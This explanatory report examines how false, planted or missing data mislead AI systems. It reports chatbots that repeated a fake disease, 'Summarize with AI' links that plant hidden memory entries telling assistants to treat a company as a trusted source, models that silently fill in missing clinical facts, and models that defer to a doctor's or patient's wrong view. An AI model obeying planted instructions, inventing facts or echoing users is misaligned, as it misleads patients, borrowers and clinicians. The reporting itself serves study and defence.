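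Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, had created this kind of void two years earlier. She and her team invented bixonimania, a condition in which too much blue light from screens supposedly turns the eyelids pink. They published two blog posts about it in early 2024, then posted two papers on a preprint server, a site where scientists share studies before peer review. The papers appeared on 26 April and 6 May.

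The papers were full of clues that they were fake. Osmanovic Thunström told Nature, whose April 2026 report made the experiment widely known, that she chose the disease's name because "mania" is a psychiatric term that no eye condition would carry. The lead author was Lazljiv Izgubljenovic of Asteria Horizon University in Nova City, California. The author, the university and the city are all invented, and Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* translates the author's name as "lying loser". According to *The fake disease that fooled AI*, in the Hindustan Times, the acknowledgements thanked a professor at Starfleet Academy for her work aboard the USS Enterprise.

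The second paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), says its trial recruited "fifty made-up individuals". It reports stronger effects in people with skin types Q and Z, though the real scale runs only from I to VI. Its "blue" light runs from 500 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green, yellow and red. Its funding came from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, "for its work in advanced trickery". The rest looks like an ordinary paper, with a control group, a 15 per cent rise in pigmentation and a p-value below 0.001.

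By April 2024 several chatbots were describing bixonimania as a real disease. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light and advised users to see an ophthalmologist. Perplexity, a service that searches the web and writes up the results, said it affected one person in 90,000. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched. Some of these answers followed direct questions about the disease, but others, according to Smithsonian magazine, came from questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. These are more worrying, because the user had never heard of the disease and the chatbots could have answered from genuine dermatology. The quoted answers don't show how often the chatbots made this error.

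The disease also got into a medical journal. In November 2024, Cureus published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, a study by Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra of 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes at a hospital in India. One sentence described bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition, linked to blue light, and cited the second fake paper. That sentence could have come from an AI tool or a careless ordinary search, and the study's measurements did not depend on it. Cureus retracted the article in March 2026 after Nature contacted the journal. On 10 April, the preprint server withdrew *Bixonimania* as fabricated, almost two years after posting it.

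By March 2026, the chatbots' answers were changing. Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed*, citing Nature, reports that Perplexity still described bixonimania as an emerging disease that month, while ChatGPT described it as probably made up or fringe. In April, a reporter for the outlet described the symptoms to Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT, and none of them mentioned bixonimania. When asked about it by name, all three said it was not a real disease.

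### Did the falsehood arrive through training or live search?

A chatbot could have picked up bixonimania through training or through live search. Osmanovic Thunström presented the experiment as a demonstration of how training data shape an LLM's answers, and the Hindustan Times also explains it through training. But the dates suggest that live search played a large part, at least at first. Developers usually finish collecting training text months before they release a model, yet the chatbots described the disease within weeks of the first blog posts. The answers from April 2024 cannot have drawn on the second paper, which did not appear until May. Perplexity routinely searches the web. The route is less clear for ChatGPT's answers to people who described symptoms, especially the later answers, because newer models could by then have learned the false papers in training.

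Some of the details may have had no source. The second paper calls the condition very rare but gives no prevalence, so Perplexity's figure of one in 90,000 either came from elsewhere in the planted material or was a hallucination. A model given an unfamiliar medical term can also produce a plausible definition from the word itself.

A developer could separate these possibilities by asking one version of a model the same question with search on and then off. If the false answer appears only with search, it came from retrieval. If it also appears without search, the developer could ask about several invented diseases that have never appeared in any publication. A model that describes those too is guessing, and one that describes only bixonimania probably learned it in training.

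The remedy depends on where the model got the falsehood. If it came from live search, removing the page or ranking it lower can correct the answer once the search index updates. Accurate coverage also helps. After April 2026, for example, a search for bixonimania would have found reports of the hoax. If the model learned the falsehood in training, withdrawing the papers does not change its parameters. The developer then has to retrain the model or supply it with better documents, though it may still follow what it learned in training.

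We can't tell from the changed answers which of these happened. About a month after Nature's report, ChatGPT told the Hindustan Times columnist that it did not recognise bixonimania as a standard medical term and that the word might be a typing error, slang or a joke. A search would probably have turned up the hoax by name, so it seems more likely that the model answered without searching. If so, it had either never learned the false papers or had learned to be more cautious about unfamiliar terms.

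### Planted memories

An entry planted in an assistant's stored memory can influence later conversations without appearing in the search results each time, as a planted web page must. It can also change how the assistant treats what it finds. If the loan officer's assistant has stored one valuation firm as a trusted source, it may give less weight to a genuine but unfavourable court report, even when it retrieves that report.

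In February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies had tried to plant such entries through "Summarize with AI" buttons. Its researchers reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days and found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. Some later accounts misstate the number of companies.

The buttons work because most major assistants let a web link open them with a prompt already filled in. The assistant receives the hidden instruction and the request for a summary as if the user had typed both. In most of the examples Microsoft reproduces, the instruction is to treat a site as an authority or a source for future citations. The most aggressive ones stored whole passages of advertising copy, with product features and selling points.

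Planting memories takes no technical skill. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools, including ready-made code and website plugins, that their makers advertise as a way to "build presence in AI memory". One of the companies in the sample sold security products. Even an honest company's site can cause problems if it has a comment section, because an assistant that treats the site as reliable may treat strangers' comments there as reliable too.

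All this is good evidence of attempts. An attempt harms someone only if the user clicks the link, the assistant stores the entry, the entry changes a later recommendation, and the user acts on it. Microsoft counted links in emails and demonstrated the storage step with a fictional website, which then appeared among an assistant's trusted sources. It did not report how many people clicked, how many entries users' assistants stored or whether anyone received worse advice. Its examples of harm, such as a business owner who puts the company's reserves into cryptocurrency and loses them, are hypothetical. In several cases its researchers could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour in Copilot, which suggests that some of the prompts had stopped working there.

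The count is also a poor estimate of how common the practice is. A button on a web page appears in email traffic only if someone sends the link, so the sample probably missed many companies that use the method. It would also have included prompts that no assistant obeyed. A better measure would be to ask assistants with and without the planted entry the same questions about lenders, clinics or law firms, and compare how often they recommend the company.

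If an assistant saves a planted entry to its memory, the entry stays there until the user or the provider deletes it, even if the company takes down the button or the search engine drops the page.

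## What goes wrong when data are missing rather than false?

A reviewer who finds a planted memory can delete it, but when data are missing there is no entry to find. How badly the gap skews a model's output depends largely on why the data are missing.

### Three kinds of missing data

Statisticians classify missing data by what the gaps depend on. Data are missing completely at random if the gaps have nothing to do with any value, recorded or not. They are missing at random if the gaps depend only on values that somebody did record, and missing not at random if the gaps depend on the missing values themselves. *Evaluating Missing Data Imputation Strategies for Environmental Mixture Models* gives the formal versions, in which M is the pattern of gaps, D_obs the recorded data and D_mis the missing data:

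Completely at random: Pr(M | D_obs, D_mis) = Pr(M)

At random: Pr(M | D_obs, D_mis) = Pr(M | D_obs)

Not at random: Pr(M | D_obs, D_mis) depends on D_mis

Suppose 100 people apply to the bank for loans. Fifty have salaries of 4,000 euros a month. The other fifty are self-employed, and 25 of them earn 3,000 and 25 earn 1,000. The average income of all 100 is 3,000.

If a burst pipe destroys twenty income forms at random, the incomes are missing completely at random. The surviving forms should still average about 3,000, so filling the gaps with that figure leaves the overall average intact, but it distorts individual predictions. Someone who earns 1,000 gets the score of a person who earns three times as much, and a salaried applicant who earns more than 3,000 gets a worse score than she deserves.

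Now suppose the bank's website reads salaries directly from payroll records but asks self-employed people to upload their accounts. Forty of the fifty don't, whatever they earn. Their incomes are missing at random, because their recorded occupation explains the gaps. The recorded average rises to about 3,667, which is far too high as an estimate of the forty's incomes. The bank can correct most of the error by instead using the average for the ten self-employed people who uploaded their accounts.

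In the third case, the twenty-five people who earn 1,000 leave the field blank because they fear a refusal. Their incomes are missing not at random. The recorded average is again 3,667, but this time using the average for their occupation doesn't help, because the only self-employed people who answered earn 3,000.

| Why incomes are missing | True average of the missing incomes | Filled with the overall average | Filled with the average for the occupation |
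|---|---|---|---|
| Burst pipe (completely at random) | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Self-employed people skip the upload (at random) | 2,000 | 3,667 | 2,000 |
| Low earners leave the field blank (not at random) | 1,000 | 3,667 | 3,000 |

In the last case the model underestimates the default risk of the applicants who can least afford the loan. Software that fills gaps with a fixed value can also misjudge applicants. If it enters zero for a missing income, it scores the applicant as having no income, whatever the reason for the gap. Entering zero for missing "other debts" makes applicants look less risky, which most helps those who are hiding debts. Filling gaps in one person's record with averages can also mislead, as when Australia's Robodebt scheme spread annual income evenly over fortnights.

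The name "missing at random" is confusing because the missing values may still differ systematically from the recorded ones, provided that other recorded variables fully account for the difference (Bhaskaran and Smeeth, 2014, *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?*). In that case, multiple imputation can work well. It fills each gap several times with different plausible values and combines the results, so the final result reflects the uncertainty about the missing value. But according to *Multiple imputation using auxiliary imputation variables that only predict missingness*, its estimates are generally biased when data are missing not at random, unless the analyst has additional information.

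Discarding incomplete records is no safer. *Critical Appraisal and Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews of Prediction Modelling Studies*, a checklist for reviewers of medical prediction models, states that data are seldom missing completely at random. The people with complete records therefore differ from the rest, and a model tested only on them gets a misleading accuracy figure. The bank also can't tell from its own records which kind of gap it has. It would have to contact some of the people who left the field blank and ask what they earn.

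### Selective labels

A lender can't find out, even by asking applicants, how the loans it never made would have turned out. Suppose 1,000 people apply, the bank lends to 600 of them, and 30 default. The default rate among borrowers is 5 per cent. The rate among all applicants could be anywhere from 3 per cent (30 in 1,000), if the other 400 would all have repaid, to 43 per cent (430 in 1,000), if they would all have defaulted.

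For N applicants, L loans and d defaults, the limits are:

d / N ≤ default rate among all applicants ≤ (d + N − L) / N

The distance between them is (N − L) / N, the share of applicants the bank refused. Ten times as many applications would not narrow the range if the refusal rate stayed the same.

A model that applies a 5 per cent default rate to everyone implies that 20 of the 400 refused applicants would have defaulted. That may be true, but no repayment record supports it. If the bank's officers were any good at spotting risky applicants, the refused group would probably have defaulted more often. A bank willing to assume that the refused applicants were riskier can narrow the range for the overall default rate to between 5 and 43 per cent, and can defend that assumption openly.

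Real ranges can be much wider. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examines applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, a US online lender. The data contain 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 ended in default, and 337,277 rejected applications. The default rate among borrowers was 16.2 per cent, but by the same arithmetic the rate among all applicants could be anything from 2.2 to 88.6 per cent. LendingClub required a credit score of at least 660 that year. About 204,000 applicants, more than half, had a lower score or no standardised score on file, and none of them received a loan. A model can compare a rejected applicant who scored 700 with borrowers who had the same score, but it must extrapolate for an applicant who scored 600 because no borrower scored that low.

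A model's decisions also determine what data the next model can learn from. Suppose the bank refuses any group whose recorded default rate is 8 per cent or more. Seasonal workers have a true default rate of 5 per cent, but the bank has lent to only ten of them. The chance of at least one default among ten such loans is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, and a single default puts the recorded rate at 10 per cent. The model then refuses seasonal workers. Next year's training data contain no new loans to them, so the next model learns the same 10 per cent and refuses them again. Wrong refusals can therefore persist much longer than wrong approvals, which soon lead to defaults that expose the mistake.

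A lender can collect some of the missing repayment data by lending to people whom the model would refuse. *Inclusive FinTech Lending via Contrastive Learning and Domain Adaptation* (2023) describes an online lender that approved every application for three weeks, although it had approved only about 37 per cent of first-time applications in the wider sample. This let the researchers compare a model's predictions with how all of those applicants repaid. The method is expensive, and it can leave some borrowers with debts they can't pay.

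*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists research on the same problem in laboratory testing, child welfare assessment and hiring. An employer never sees how a rejected candidate would have done the job, and a hospital has no result for a patient it never tested.

### Proxy labels, and what an absent record can reveal

A proxy label is a measurable quantity that developers use in training in place of the outcome that matters. For example, they may use the cost of a patient's care instead of how much care the patient needs. Selective labels leave some people without a recorded outcome. With a proxy label, the outcome that matters may be missing for everyone, but the table has no empty cells because the proxy is recorded instead.

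Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) give several examples from medicine in *Biases in electronic health record data*. A diabetes code carries the date of the doctor's diagnosis, which may be long after the disease began. The billing code for a visit may reflect reimbursement rules more than the patient's reason for coming. The paper also cites research in which financial incentives to screen for depression greatly increased new depression-related diagnoses. A model trained on such codes could treat the effect of a payment change as a change in patients' health.

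Their main experiment tested whether a doctor's decision to order a laboratory test carries information apart from the result. They took the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals in 2005 and 2006 and tried to predict who would be alive three years later. After adjusting for age, sex and race, they found that the mere presence of an order was associated with survival for 233 of 272 common tests. Orders for 211 of these tests were associated with lower survival. Orders for the other 22, which included cholesterol tests, tended to be part of routine check-ups and were associated with higher survival.

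The time of a test often predicted three-year survival better than its result did. Patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am had a three-year survival rate of 85.4 per cent. For patients tested at 4 pm, the rate was 93.0 per cent with an abnormally low count and 91.4 per cent with an abnormally high one. The hour predicts survival because doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, not because it affects anyone's health. Among the 174 tests for which timing or result improved the prediction, timing was the better predictor in 118.

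If a developer fills a missing test result with a normal value, the model loses the information that no doctor thought the test necessary. Keeping only patients with full records introduces a different bias, because it leaves mostly sick patients. In *Hidden in plain sight* (2014), Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics and found that those in a severe health category had about five times as many days with laboratory results as the healthiest.

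A common compromise, which *Hidden Tails* uses for its loan data, is to fill the gap with the median and add a field that marks the value as missing. The model can then learn from the absence, but what it learns reflects the habits of one hospital or lender. If a hospital begins to run a test on every patient it admits, an order for that test no longer signals a doctor's concern, but the model's predictions will still rely on the old pattern until someone retrains it. An absence can also have several causes. A thin credit file, for example, may belong to a young person, a recent immigrant or someone who prefers cash.

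### When does a gap matter?

A gap in the data matters when some plausible value of the missing item would change the recommendation. If any gap were enough to make a recommendation unsupported, every recommendation would be unsupported, because no doctor has every test result and no bank knows everything about a borrower.

Medical scoring systems make the test precise. Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *ClinDet-Bench*, illustrate it with CHADS₂, a score for stroke risk in patients with an irregular heartbeat called atrial fibrillation. A patient gets one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of at least 75, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A total of two or more means high risk. Let S_min be the lowest total that the known facts allow, S_max the highest, and T the threshold. The missing items matter if

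S_min < T ≤ S_max

An 80-year-old with heart failure already has two points, so an unknown diabetes status can't change the classification. A 60-year-old with high blood pressure and no other known risk factors has one point, or three if he has had a stroke, so the score can't be used to classify his risk if his stroke history is missing. Several gaps together can also affect the classification even if no single gap would. A 60-year-old whose blood pressure and diabetes status are both unknown gets one point for either condition but two for both.

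A loan requires more judgement because an undisclosed debt could be any size. A secret debt of ten million euros would rule out any application, but few applicants have one. Suppose the carpenter has 900 euros left each month after living costs, the van loan would take 300, and the bank wants him to keep at least 200 in reserve. Undisclosed debt payments of up to 400 euros a month would make no difference. An ordinary car loan could cost more than that, so the bank should check for other debts before it recommends the van loan. If he had 3,000 euros left each month, only payments above 2,500 would matter, and the bank could reasonably treat them as implausible.

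Sometimes nobody can get the missing data in time. When an unconscious patient arrives at hospital alone, for example, the doctor must still act. A decision-support system can help by showing which missing fact would change its recommendation, so that someone keeps looking for it.

### What LLMs do with an incomplete case

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) was the broadest test before 2026 of whether LLMs recognise such gaps. The paper gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The benchmark combines 20 data sets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. The researchers created some of these by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. They tested 20 LLMs and used another LLM to judge whether each response abstained, which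 included asking for clarification or expressing uncertainty. The judge was 88 per cent accurate on a sample that people had labelled.

The models almost always declined to answer one set of questions that nobody can answer, but almost never declined on MediQ, a set of medical cases with incomplete patient information. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24 per cent less, on average, than the models they were built from. They often invented the missing facts, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing uncertainty in their reasoning.

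GPT-4o and o1, now old, were among the strongest models in that experiment. Watanabe and colleagues tested eight LLMs, including several released in late 2025, on 94 invented cases based on 16 medical scores. They first asked each model to explain the scores and used only those it explained correctly, so its errors can't be due to not knowing the rules. Some cases gave all the facts, some lacked information that wasn't needed for the answer, and others lacked information that was. The models had to answer "met", "not met" or "unable to determine". A second prompt told them to reason step by step and to answer "unable to determine" if unsure. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

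| Model | All facts given, plain prompt | Gap doesn't matter, plain prompt | Gap doesn't matter, cautious prompt | Gap matters, plain prompt | Gap matters, cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93 | 85 | 85 | 11 | 57 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 100 | 100 | 43 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 | 93 | 93 | 57 | 77 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95 | 81 | 62 | 64 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96 | 89 | 89 | 32 | 43 |

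With the plain prompt, GPT-5.2 gave a definite answer to most of the cases that had no definite answer. The researchers examined 125 errors made with a third prompt, which asked only for step-by-step reasoning. In 102 of them (81.6 per cent), the model had filled in a plausible value for the missing item, usually by assuming that a condition the case did not mention was absent.

Watanabe and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that fewer premature answers inevitably mean more needless abstention. The cautious prompt improved all eight models on cases where the missing information mattered, and six of them did no worse on cases where it didn't. However, each percentage is based on only about thirty cases, and even in the best result, one in seven undeterminable cases still received a definite answer.

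Multiple-choice tests have produced similar findings. In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) removed the correct answer from medical questions and added the option "I abstain". The models rarely chose it, even when the researchers hid the question. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) found that an explicit option to abstain increased safe abstention more than a larger model or a more elaborate prompt did.

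A doctor needs a model that can ask for missing facts as well as abstain, because a single question may be enough to fill the gap. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen 3.8 27B the same 50 synthetic patients. Each patient appeared four times, with 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the evidence. The models could diagnose, ask for one more item of evidence or hand the case to a clinician, but they were not told how much evidence was missing. At least two models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 cases. Gemini diagnosed 92 per cent of patients when it had 75 per cent of the evidence. Qwen asked for more evidence in half the cases where it already had all of it.

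Yang and Wu then tested whether Qwen's questions helped by comparing, in 105 cases, the item it had chosen with one drawn at random from the same patient's record. Qwen made a diagnosis in 67.6 per cent of cases with its chosen item and 57.1 per cent with the random one. Its chosen item may have made it more likely to make a diagnosis, but the difference was statistically uncertain. About two-thirds of its diagnoses were correct in both conditions. When Qwen could only diagnose or abstain, it made 32 wrong diagnoses and 105 correct ones. Adding the option to ask or defer prevented 14 of the wrong diagnoses, but also 43 of the correct ones.

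These results don't show which model behaved best because nobody had determined the right action for each case. GPT ran with its reasoning switched off, so its figures are a poor guide to how the strongest current models perform when they can reason through a case.

People who seek legal help without a lawyer may leave out important facts because they don't know which ones matter. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which LLMs were given incomplete requests of various kinds and filled in the missing details without saying so 41.1 per cent of the time.

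### Why training favours an answer

One reason for this behaviour is that most tests developers use to compare models reward a lucky guess but not an admission of ignorance. Kalai and colleagues reviewed influential tests and found that only one, WildBench, gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty.

Training can create the same incentive. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, and the rewarded ones become more likely. If every training problem has a checkable solution, the model is never rewarded for asking for a missing fact such as the dog's weight. Kirichenko and colleagues looked for this effect in Tülu 3, a family of models with a published version from each stage of training. Learning from example answers and from human preferences improved abstention in most situations, but not when the context lacked a necessary fact. The researchers suspect that the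 training examples included too few such cases. A final stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers then reduced abstention.

Developers can change the incentive by penalising wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, an error loses c points and abstaining earns nothing. A model with probability p of being right then earns p − c(1 − p) on average by answering, which is positive only when p > c / (1 + c). With a three-point penalty, answering is worthwhile only if the model is more than 75 per cent likely to be right. *EARS* (2026) describes newer training methods, including one that rewards a model both for abstaining and for asking a useful follow-up question. The training cases need to include gaps that don't matter as well as gaps that do. Otherwise a model can earn the reward by abstaining whenever a field is empty, and it would then refuse to classify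 the 80-year-old with heart failure.

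## How do bad inputs lead to harm in health care?

AI recommendations are used at several points in health care. Triage software advises on how urgently a patient needs attention, often before the patient has spoken to anyone. Other systems propose diagnoses to a doctor, suggest the next test or recommend a drug. An insurer may use a prediction of how long a patient will need nursing care when deciding what to pay for.

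A missed diagnosis or a falsely reassuring triage result can delay treatment until it no longer works, and a dangerous drug can injure the patient directly. A wrong coverage prediction can end care the patient still needs. If the errors fall mostly on one group, care also becomes unequal.

Denied care is hard to study from outside because insurers hold the records. In 2023 the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth, a US insurer, alleging that it had cut off nursing care based on an algorithm called nH Predict. The company denied that the tool makes coverage decisions. We can't determine from the lawsuit how often such predictions are wrong.

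### Two older tools in real use

Some of the best evidence from real patients' records concerns statistical models that predate LLMs. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* on a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. Its developers had trained it to predict the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to it, so the algorithm gave them lower scores. Among patients who scored high enough for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

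The algorithm would have been biased even if every cost in those records was accurate, because cost is a poor measure of illness in people who can't easily get treatment. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84 per cent. New York's regulators asked UnitedHealth, the manufacturer's parent company, to stop using the algorithm unless it could show that the bias was gone. The research documents unequal selection for a real programme, but it doesn't show how much worse anyone's health became without a place in it.

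Epic, a large US supplier of medical records software, built a model to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of it on more than 38,000 hospital stays. The model missed 67 per cent of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all stays. Only 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so a doctor would have to assess about eight of them to find one case.

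The model also added little to what doctors already knew. Of the 2,552 hospital stays with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 (7 per cent) that doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics. The health news outlet STAT reported that one of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics, which usually means the doctor already suspects an infection. Epic disputed the Michigan results, but in 2022 it overhauled the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. Wong and colleagues measured missed warnings and false alarms, but did not establish whether any patient died because of them.

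### When a doctor's reasoning misleads the model

An LLM can also pick up a doctor's suspicion more directly, when the doctor types it in. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested this on 61 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. They used 21 variants of eight models, where a variant is a model with a particular setting for how much it reasons before answering. Each variant had to list the likely diagnoses and recommend next steps.

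In the first condition, the model received only the case. In the second, it also received expert notes that included the correct diagnosis among several possibilities and listed suitable next steps. In the third, the notes omitted the correct diagnosis and proposed steps that an inexperienced doctor might plausibly take but could delay the diagnosis or hurt the patient. The researchers always instructed the model to analyse the case independently and not to copy the doctor. They ran every case twenty times in each condition.

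Misleading notes reduced the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by 5.4 percentage points on average. The drop was statistically significant for 14 of the 21 model variants. The share fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o, the oldest OpenAI model tested, but barely fell for Gemini 3 Pro. Expert notes raised the share for every variant, by 20.4 points on average. Part of that gain probably came from copying, since the notes contained the correct diagnosis.

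More reasoning helped some models. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points with its reasoning switched off, but only 1.7 to 4.4 at the higher settings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no consistent improvement as its reasoning allowance grew.

Lopez and colleagues then counted how many of the harmful next steps the models repeated. Clinicians had used a World Health Organization scale to rate each of 246 steps by the worst harm it might cause. The table gives the percentage of steps that a model repeated in at least one of the twenty runs.

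| Possible harm | Average of 21 variants | GPT-4o | GPT-5, high reasoning | Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | Average after majority filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4 | 89.8 | 59.3 | 39.0 | 21.8 |
| Moderate | 54.6 | 87.9 | 48.5 | 34.3 | 23.0 |
| Severe | 41.0 | 90.2 | 37.7 | 31.1 | 9.7 |
| Death | 32.1 | 77.8 | 25.9 | 11.1 | 5.3 |

These figures overstate the risk of any single answer, because a step counts even if it appears in only one of twenty repetitions. They also include steps that a model might have proposed without the notes. Adding the notes to the case raised Gemini 3 Pro's overlap with the harmful steps by about half a percentage point at most, so the notes caused little of what appears in its column. GPT-4o's overlap rose by 34.2 points. The percentages imply that the deadliest category had only 27 steps, so a single step changes that row by almost four points.

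The last column shows the effect of a simple safeguard. A hospital can run the same case many times and keep only the recommendations that appear in more than half of the answers. This removed most of the harmful steps, but also 20.5 per cent of the helpful steps that experts had suggested. It worked less well for the most compliant models, such as GPT-4o, which still repeated 29.6 per cent of the potentially fatal steps in most of its runs.

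Another safeguard was to add a sentence to the doctor's notes saying that the doctor was unsure of the reasoning. In the three models tested this way, the added sentence recovered the correct diagnoses lost to misleading notes and kept the benefit of expert notes. A hospital could therefore add it to every request, which matters because a doctor who is confidently wrong would not add it. With this sentence, a warning that the user was inexperienced, or both, the models repeated far fewer of the mildly and moderately harmful steps. These prompts did not reliably reduce the share of potentially fatal steps that GPT-5 repeated, which was 40.7 per cent without any safeguard and between 37.0 and 51.9 per cent with the different prompts.

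A medical student drafted the harmful steps in the misleading notes and a clinician checked them, so the notes were partly artificial. However, Lopez and colleagues also gave GPT-4o notes that 28 real clinicians had written in an earlier trial. With these notes, the share of answers that included at least three of the clinician's next steps rose from 12.6 to 75.2 per cent. They found similar effects on GPT-4o's diagnoses when the clinician had missed the correct diagnosis.

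### Why an echo looks like a second opinion

A second opinion is useful because a colleague who reaches the same diagnosis independently would probably not have made the same mistake. If a model agrees with the doctor whether the doctor is right or wrong, its agreement is worth very little. Let r be the probability that the doctor is right, a the probability that the adviser agrees with a correct diagnosis, and b the probability that the adviser agrees with a wrong one. Then:

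P(doctor is right, given agreement) = r·a / (r·a + (1 − r)·b)

Suppose the doctor is right in 80 per cent of cases, and a colleague agrees with 90 per cent of the correct diagnoses and 20 per cent of the wrong ones. When the colleague agrees, the probability that the diagnosis is correct rises to 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.04), or about 95 per cent.

Lopez and colleagues measured something close to these rates for LLMs by having a simulated clinician argue with the model. When GPT-4o had chosen a wrong diagnosis and the clinician argued for the correct one, it switched every time. When it had chosen the correct diagnosis and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one, it switched 97 per cent of the time. If a is 100 per cent and b is 97 per cent, GPT-4o's agreement raises the probability that the doctor is right from 80 to 80.5 per cent. This is a rough illustration, because the two rates come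 from different sets of cases.

A doctor can't see this weakness in the answer. The model's analysis includes the doctor's own suggestion, with supporting reasons, without identifying its source. Open flattery would at least put the doctor on guard. Instructing the model to be independent makes the problem worse if the doctor knows about the instruction, because it gives the doctor a reason to trust the model's agreement.

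Stubborn models often reject valid corrections. The reasoning variants of GPT-5 gave up a correct diagnosis in only 5.6 to 7.3 per cent of these arguments, but accepted only about 27 per cent of valid corrections. For compliant models, Lopez and colleagues recommend asking for the model's view before telling it the doctor's. The model then cannot simply repeat the doctor's view, unless someone has already written the same suspicion into the patient's record. The experiment did not test how doctors respond when a model repeats a suspicion it was given, although trials with deliberately wrong AI advice have found that some doctors follow it.

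### Patients who leave things out

Patients rarely know which symptoms matter. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use one of three LLMs or whatever source they would normally use at home. Each participant read one or two invented medical scenarios, named the conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

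When given the full scenario, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and the right action in 56.3 per cent. People who used the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and the right action in less than 44.2 per cent. They chose the right action about as often as the control group but were worse at identifying conditions.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The models also gave inconsistent answers to similar messages. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in much the same words, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

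But incomplete input explains less than half of the gap. On average, the three models named a relevant condition in about 69 per cent of conversations, some 26 points below their result with the full scenario. The remaining drop of at least 34 points came from participants leaving correct conditions that a model had mentioned out of their final answers. The models offered an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and participants were poor at choosing between them. Better questions from the models would therefore solve only part of the problem. The three models date from 2024, so the experiment does not show how people would fare with current ones.

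### Patients who tell a slanted story

A patient can also give all the facts but present them to fit a wrong explanation. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) used an LLM to simulate such patients. It paired each of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam with a plausible wrong answer. The simulated patient believed that answer, stressed whatever seemed to support it and played down the rest, but did not withhold or invent facts. After three rounds of conversation, the model under test had to choose among the question's four options.

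All six models were less accurate with a biased patient than with a neutral one. GPT-4o fell from 82.3 to 73.8 per cent, Gemini 1.5 Pro from 72.8 to 65.8 per cent, and the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo from 64 to 25 per cent, which is what random guessing would achieve. The relevant facts were still in the conversation, so a better reading of them could have supported the correct answer.

Zuo and colleagues also report that more than a third of each model's errors matched the patient's belief, and treat this as a sign that the models were conforming. This is weaker evidence than the loss of accuracy. Each question had three wrong options, so a third of random errors would match the patient's belief, and the researchers had deliberately given the patient the most tempting wrong option.

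Prompts that told the models to watch for bias helped little. Passing the finished conversation to a separate reasoning model, o1-mini, improved accuracy by roughly 10 to 39 points for most of the models. Some of that gain may be because o1-mini is better at exam questions. All the models are now old, and simulated patients are an imperfect substitute for people. When Bean and colleagues replaced their human participants with simulated ones, the simulated participants did better, and their results hardly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult.

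Relatives and friends can slant an account too. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested OpenAI's consumer health service on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. Some versions added a comment that family or friends thought the symptoms were nothing serious. In borderline cases, where doctors considered two levels of urgency reasonable, the comment raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3 to 13.3 per cent. Almost all the changed recommendations stayed within the range the doctors accepted, and the comment had no significant effect in clear cases. Nor did the patient's race or sex have a significant effect, but there were too few data to rule out a meaningful difference.

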